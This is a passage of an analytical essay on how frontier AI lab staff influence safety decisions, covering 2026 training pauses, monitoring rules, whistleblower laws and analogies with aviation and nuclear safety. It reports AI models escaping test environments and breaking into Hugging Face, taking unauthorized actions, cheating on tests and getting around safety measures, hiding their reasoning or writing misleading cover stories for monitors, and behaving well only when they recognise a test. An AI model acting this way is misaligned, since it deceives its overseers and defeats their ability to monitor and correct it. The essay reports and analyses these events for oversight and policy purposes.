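The signatories also had to compromise on the wording. Nate Soares, of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, was glad the letter existed but thought it played down the danger. He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Mowshowitz was probably right, because the signatories disagreed, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague who posts as @viemccoy signed but opposed stopping.

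### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

By September the heads of the labs were going further than the letter. Amodei called for a slowdown less than a week after Jacob Coxon resigned, and Altman backed him. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Altman has also described Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

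The timing suggests that staff had some effect, but Anthropic took its position before the summer's protests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. That was almost eight weeks before the letter and three months before Coxon resigned. The executives were also under pressure from politicians. In a letter dated 4 September and posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together on pacing, warning that their rush could otherwise end in catastrophe.

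Anthropic's call has a more cynical explanation. A warning that AI may soon improve itself could make the company's products sound valuable, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing only days before the call, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, so they evidently did not think the warnings were good for business.

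Pachocki's case is better evidence of influence than the letter, because he made a specific proposal and his chief executive endorsed it. But as chief scientist he is one of OpenAI's leaders, so his success is weak evidence of what an ordinary safety researcher could achieve. Both he and Altman were still only proposing limits that would bind their competitors too.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work that summer. For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 18 August, when it explained the decision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached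 the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It did not mention pressure from staff.

Nolan wrote that both companies acted partly in response to the growing concern that had produced the July letter. The order of events suggests that the letter itself did not start OpenAI's pause. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. By the day after the letter came out, Mowshowitz had cited a podcast in which Altman described a partial halt.

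Safety staff may have had more influence through the framework than through the letter. According to Nolan, OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the Critical level until it could build better controls. Such a pledge gives executives a reason to stop when a test shows that a model has reached that level, even if they don't want to hear from the people who ran the test. It is still unclear whether OpenAI would have paused over Astra alone, because it was already dealing with the break-in.

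The break-in did more to change OpenAI's monitoring rules than the two employees who had asked executives for closer monitoring months earlier, without success. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

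The two employees eventually got the kind of protection they had wanted, probably in a stricter form. But their warning did not bring it about in time, and OpenAI could have put some of it in place before anyone was harmed.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Altman as saying that getting safety right matters more than "any company's momentum", but points out that the pause was narrower than the word implies. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, as Nolan reports. This may not have been the run it was holding back, but the company had clearly not stopped trying to build stronger models.

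Anthropic paused training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company used the time to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious behaviour. Engineers designed the classifier so that training would not reward a model for learning to evade it. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments remain closed until someone reviews them by hand.

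Anthropic had previously argued that it would not need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It told Axios that it had paused to introduce real-time monitoring and better isolate its test environments. Many of its staff wanted to slow down, as Samuel Marks later said, and some of them presumably argued for the pause. But the incidents are enough to explain what both companies did, and there is little public evidence that staff pressure was decisive at either.

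### Requests that failed

The two employees' warning failed, and OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power the company had publicly promised it.

Staff have also struggled to keep their employers away from a lucrative customer, the military. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits on AI use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the two companies were meanwhile negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The letter had almost as many signatures as *Pacing the Frontier* had on its first day, but its signatories were asking their own employers to risk losing business.

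The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 made recommendations after they were fired. If OpenAI acts on those recommendations, the researchers will have won at least part of the argument despite losing their jobs. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only so much dissent. OpenAI denies that it fired them for dissenting.

The expense of a request only partly explains whether it succeeded. OpenAI refused to risk even a delay before the break-in, but accepted expensive monitoring afterward, when a second accident would have been worse. Staff seem to do best when their request burdens the company little, or when an accident has made refusing it look riskier.

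### Which employees have leverage?

AI labs depend on researchers who know how to make the next model better, and there are too few of them. Curi reports that competition for the most sought-after has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They also get favourable terms for receiving their shares and considerable freedom to say what they like online. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. A company willing to pay $100 million to keep a researcher may also be willing to drop a political position that the researcher hates.

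These researchers can also leave easily. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic by July. When a lab loses a leading researcher to a competitor, its own work slows down and the competitor's speeds up.

Most safety staff are easier to replace than capability researchers. If someone who tests models or writes safety reports resigns, the company may have to delay a report or give the work to a colleague, whereas losing someone who understands how to train the next model may delay the model itself. Capability researchers can therefore have more influence over safety than safety staff do. For safety staff without this leverage, Buck Shlegeris's advice to make themselves easier to accommodate than to fire is probably realistic.

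Scarce skills protect an advocate only if the company needs those skills. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had led the industry's position paper on monitoring AI reasoning. Few people could have replaced them in that work, but OpenAI could keep building models without them.

Even the most valuable researchers may lose their leverage. Mowshowitz expects lab employees to lose influence over time and urges them to organise while they still have it. Axios reports that in June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. If AI systems take over more of the research as well, labs will have less reason to fear losing human researchers, and the July signatories will be less able to object to the automation they feared.

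Curi concludes that some researchers have become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI safety and regulation. That is plausible for the companies' public statements and perhaps for the laws they support. There is much less evidence that researchers decide what the companies train or when they release it.

### Fears about unreleased models

In November staff raised an issue that the companies would find much harder to concede. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were far more powerful than anything on the market and that researchers had found them difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

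The sources said that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model also gets better at cheating, including by getting around safety measures. They also said that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch this, because the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

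Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark in September that the most senior people were the most worried, though he worked at Anthropic and Mills did not say where these employees worked.

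OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

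Anthropic's objection to internal-only use is a good one. Keeping a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it, but does not stop it from escaping during a test. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Internal-only use also would not remove the incentive to keep building stronger models, since a lab can profit from their work without selling access to them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

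Mills's sources are anonymous, and it is unclear how many people "many employees" refers to at two companies with more than 15,000 staff between them. But the sources' worries are consistent with what Marks, Evan Hubinger and Pachocki have said under their own names. If the staff who want to stop training prevail, the companies will have to give up far more than a donation or two weeks of training. Neither company committed in its reply to withholding a particular model.

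## Can laws and fixed procedures replace trust?

David Robinson, who wrote many of OpenAI's safety procedures, left the company convinced that they were not enough. He helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he urged AI labs to learn from industries that have managed dangerous machines for decades. Pilots and nuclear workers have formal protection when they report a danger. Safety staff in AI labs have mostly relied on their colleagues' trust, although some have also had a law to rely on since January 2026.

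### Robinson's case for running labs like nuclear plants

Robinson criticised OpenAI's "iterative deployment" as trial and error, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. He wanted labs to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as nuclear plants and busy airports do, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny reports that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

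One of his examples dates from after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards. According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run but did not shut the model down. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breaches covered this run, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed.

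OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the week of the essay because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, and this decision is some evidence for its claim. But Robinson was also worried about accidents during training and testing, which cancelling a launch does not prevent.

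Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed with Robinson that practices that were good enough a year earlier no longer prevented serious accidents. Boaz Barak, who still worked there, pointed out that aviation learned its safety lessons from crashes, while the industry was growing slowly enough to absorb them. He compared the last few years of AI to going straight from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers. This is a problem for Robinson's comparison, because the industries he admires also learned by trial and error. AI labs can adopt those industries' methods, but they lack the decades of accident reports that showed which methods work.

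Redundancy may also protect an AI lab less than it protects a reactor. Suppose a lab has three independent safety checks, each of which misses a dangerous model one time in ten. All three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises the tests and therefore behaves well in all three, the chance that it gets through rises to about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher. A fourth check of the same kind would hardly help. Apollo Research reportedly concluded that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that good behaviour in them could not show whether it was aligned. Robinson seems to have seen this difficulty. He wanted labs to borrow from older industries, but also to work out, before building much stronger models, how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching.

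### How pilots and nuclear workers report danger

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. They told United, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

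The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by asking pilots to report such mistakes. Few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic now sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it and may call the sender for more detail. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of the report. They also warn the FAA or an airline of any urgent hazard and add the report to a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports.

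The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed the report within ten days, the violation was not deliberate, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year, when a report could lead to punishment. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting with protection from penalties, and controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year. Incidents had presumably not become sixty times more common, so nearly all of the increase must be incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. The figures do not show how many accidents the extra reports prevented, which is harder to measure because airline accidents are rare.

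In the American nuclear industry, workers can take a concern to their employer or directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. The commission decides whether to inspect the plant, open an investigation or ask the company for an explanation. It also keeps its own inspectors at each site, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate her with back pay.

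These legal protections against retaliation had existed for years without making it safe to raise concerns at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer there, objected in the early 1990s that the company was moving hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than its licence allowed. He got little response from his managers and took the matter to the NRC. His case became widely known only when Time put it on its cover in March 1996. That October the NRC ordered the owner to pay for an independent body to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns. The NRC was eventually able to force a change, but nobody has that power over the culture of an AI lab.

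### Where the comparison fails

Air traffic controllers agree on what a near miss is because they can check whether two aircraft were far enough apart. AI staff have no such agreement about the worst dangers, but they now have more common ground about lesser incidents. If a model breaks out of a test environment or switches off its own log, something has plainly gone wrong, whatever anyone thinks about the risk of extinction. Labs could collect reports of such events without first settling the argument about extinction.

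A more serious difference is that AI has no independent regulator. NASA can promise pilots confidentiality because it has no power to punish them and no product to sell, and a nuclear worker can call a regulator that can shut the plant. No American agency licenses frontier models before release. At OpenAI, a committee of the company's own board makes the final decision on safety. The committee has expertise, since Paul Christiano, who has warned that loss of control could come very soon, joined it in September 2026. But it is still part of the company whose launch it would be stopping.

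Secrecy is the third difficulty. Airlines compete on fares and routes, and lose little when a competitor learns that a warning light was confusing. A report about a frontier model might reveal how the lab trained it, or help criminals get around its safeguards. NASA removes the names from its reports and publishes the rest. An AI reporting system would also have to remove technical details, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in autumn 2026 shows how easily people can disagree about which details are harmless.

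### What protects AI staff now

Legal protection depends on where employees work, what their job is and whom they tell. The table lists the main arrangements as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues |
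| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of law, failure to deal with a serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or public authorities, and sometimes the public |
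| Company policies | Usually staff | Safety concerns and breaches of company policy | The company, including its board |

#### California

SB 53 matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as passed, forbids AI developers to punish covered employees for certain disclosures or to make contracts that prevent those disclosures. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human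 oversight.

Employees can use a state hotline, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports every quarter to officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her considerably, because the company holds most of the records.

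The act also gives legal force to some of the companies' own promises. A large developer that does not follow its published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a breach of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report such violations, but the act protects only those whose employment contracts are governed by California law.

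Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the act for leaving out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most of a lab's own employees. She also finds the remedies unclear, since the act mentions court orders and lawyers' fees but not back pay or compensation. She thinks the definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires actual harm, sets a very high bar for whistleblowers. That seems too pessimistic, because the definition determines which employees are covered, and those employees can report a danger before anyone is hurt. Lawrence Lessig, who represented the right-to-warn signatories, would prefer to protect anyone who reports in good faith. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* notes that this easier standard applies only to the anonymous internal channel.

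The act is weakest at collecting near misses, which is what aviation does best. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls and had greatly increased the risk of catastrophe by doing so. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year, which will give the first official indication of whether anyone uses these rights.

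#### The federal bill

Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover far more people than SB 53 and set no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. According to Luskin, employees would have to prove only that they had acted in good faith, not that anyone had broken the law, and companies could not force them into private arbitration. As introduced, the bill would also cover reports of a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, which could include a launch that breaks no law. Congress does not seem to have passed it by December 2026.

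#### Europe

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees can report directly to a public authority, and the European AI Office has run an anonymous channel since November 2025. They can also go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if they have already reported the problem and nobody has acted in time. This is close to the fourth principle proposed in the right-to-warn letter, except that the employee must normally be reporting a breach of the law.

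That condition is less restrictive than it sounds, since the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The main gap is that most frontier-lab employees work in California and have no European employment rights. Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law. It protects disclosures about a danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, but sets stricter conditions for telling the press.

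#### Company policies and embedded evaluators

Company policies can cover less serious concerns than any of these laws do, and they are usually the quickest way to raise one. OpenAI has its Raising Concerns Policy, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety framework anonymously. But the company investigates itself, so staff can't report to a recipient with no stake in the outcome, as pilots can with NASA.

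Outside evaluators who work inside a lab could partly fill that role. OpenAI published principles for this work on 22 September 2026, and Anthropic also plans to admit evaluators. They would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, but their position would be much less secure. The government employs the inspectors and the law guarantees them access, whereas an evaluator can stay only as long as the contract lasts. SB 53 protects neither the evaluators nor employees who confide in them, so the contracts would have to protect both. At a minimum, the contracts should state which employees may talk to the evaluators without asking a manager first, and whether the evaluators may publicly disagree with a launch.

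### A lawful launch that looks dangerous

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tests a model that her company will release in a week. The model has passed every test the company's framework requires, but she has noticed that it often recognises the tests. She thinks there is a 2% chance that criminals could use it for a cyberattack costing billions of dollars. Her manager has read her analysis and thinks the chance is negligible. The company has not broken any laws or promises.

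The act covers her because assessing such risks is her job. She can use the anonymous channel, but the act requires only a monthly update and a quarterly report to directors, and by then the model will have been on sale for weeks. She can also call the attorney general. The company could not lawfully punish her for the call if a court later agreed that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. She would have to decide whether to call without knowing if a 2% chance meets that standard.

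Even if the attorney general believed her, SB 53 allows fines for breaking its rules but provides no power to stop a launch that complies with them. The law would protect her, but nobody she told would have to act. It would not protect her if she went to a reporter or to METR instead. Luskin thinks it is unclear whether even a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

A colleague who trains models and shares her fear has less legal protection. SB 53 doesn't protect him for warning the attorney general about the danger, because assessing such risks is not part of his job and he has no violation to report. He might have a claim under California's general rule against dismissals that violate public policy, but he would have to sue to find out. Jacob Coxon, whose warning reached more people than any other employee's, worked on training models.

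Under the federal bill, both would probably have protection, but neither would have any more power to delay the launch. In Paris, they could argue that the company had failed to reduce a serious risk, and the authority hearing them could act. In a nuclear plant, the researcher could go to an on-site inspector. As things stand, her best chance within the week is still to persuade the head of the launch team, who will listen if he trusts her.

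### Do formal rights make colleagues guarded?

Achiam's objection to the right-to-warn letter also applies, in a weaker form, to laws like these. An engineer who knows that a safety researcher may report his remarks to the attorney general may stop making them. Managers may put less in writing and invite lawyers to meetings that used to be informal. A company that fears lawsuits might also prefer to appoint safety staff who are unlikely to use their rights.

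But colleagues have to accept much less under the laws than they would have under the letter. In the earlier invented example, a safety researcher's review was worth 5 units to the product team and a public leak did 200 units of harm, so the team would accept at most a 2.5% chance of a leak. A confidential report to an official might do only 20 units of harm, mostly through time spent answering questions. The team should then invite her as long as it thinks the chance of a report is below 25%. SB 53 protects only disclosures made to people who have good reason to keep a company's secrets, and this probably does more to preserve trust than any promise by employees to be reasonable.

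Clear rules can also protect trust directly, as the confusion after OpenAI's dismissals suggests. If the rules specify what a researcher may tell an evaluator, she does not have to guess, and her manager does not have to wonder what she meant by a vague message.

Denmark's experience supports this reply, since formal protection made controllers far more open. However, they were mostly reporting their own mistakes, and the protection covered them for those mistakes. The laws for AI staff protect the person who reports a danger but not the engineer who caused it. If an engineer tells a colleague over lunch that he forgot to isolate a test environment, she can report it safely, but he may still lose his job, so he has good reason to keep quiet. Aviation solved this problem, and labs could copy the solution without waiting for legislation by promising not to punish honest mistakes that staff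 report promptly and by having an outside body receive the reports.

Robinson did not expect "specific rules or new laws" to be enough without a change of culture. He wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, and concluded that much of the pressure for safety must come from outside the company. Laws can supply some of that pressure and make speaking up less risky. But U.S. laws do not yet give anyone who hears a warning about a lawful launch both the independence to judge the warning and the power to delay the launch.
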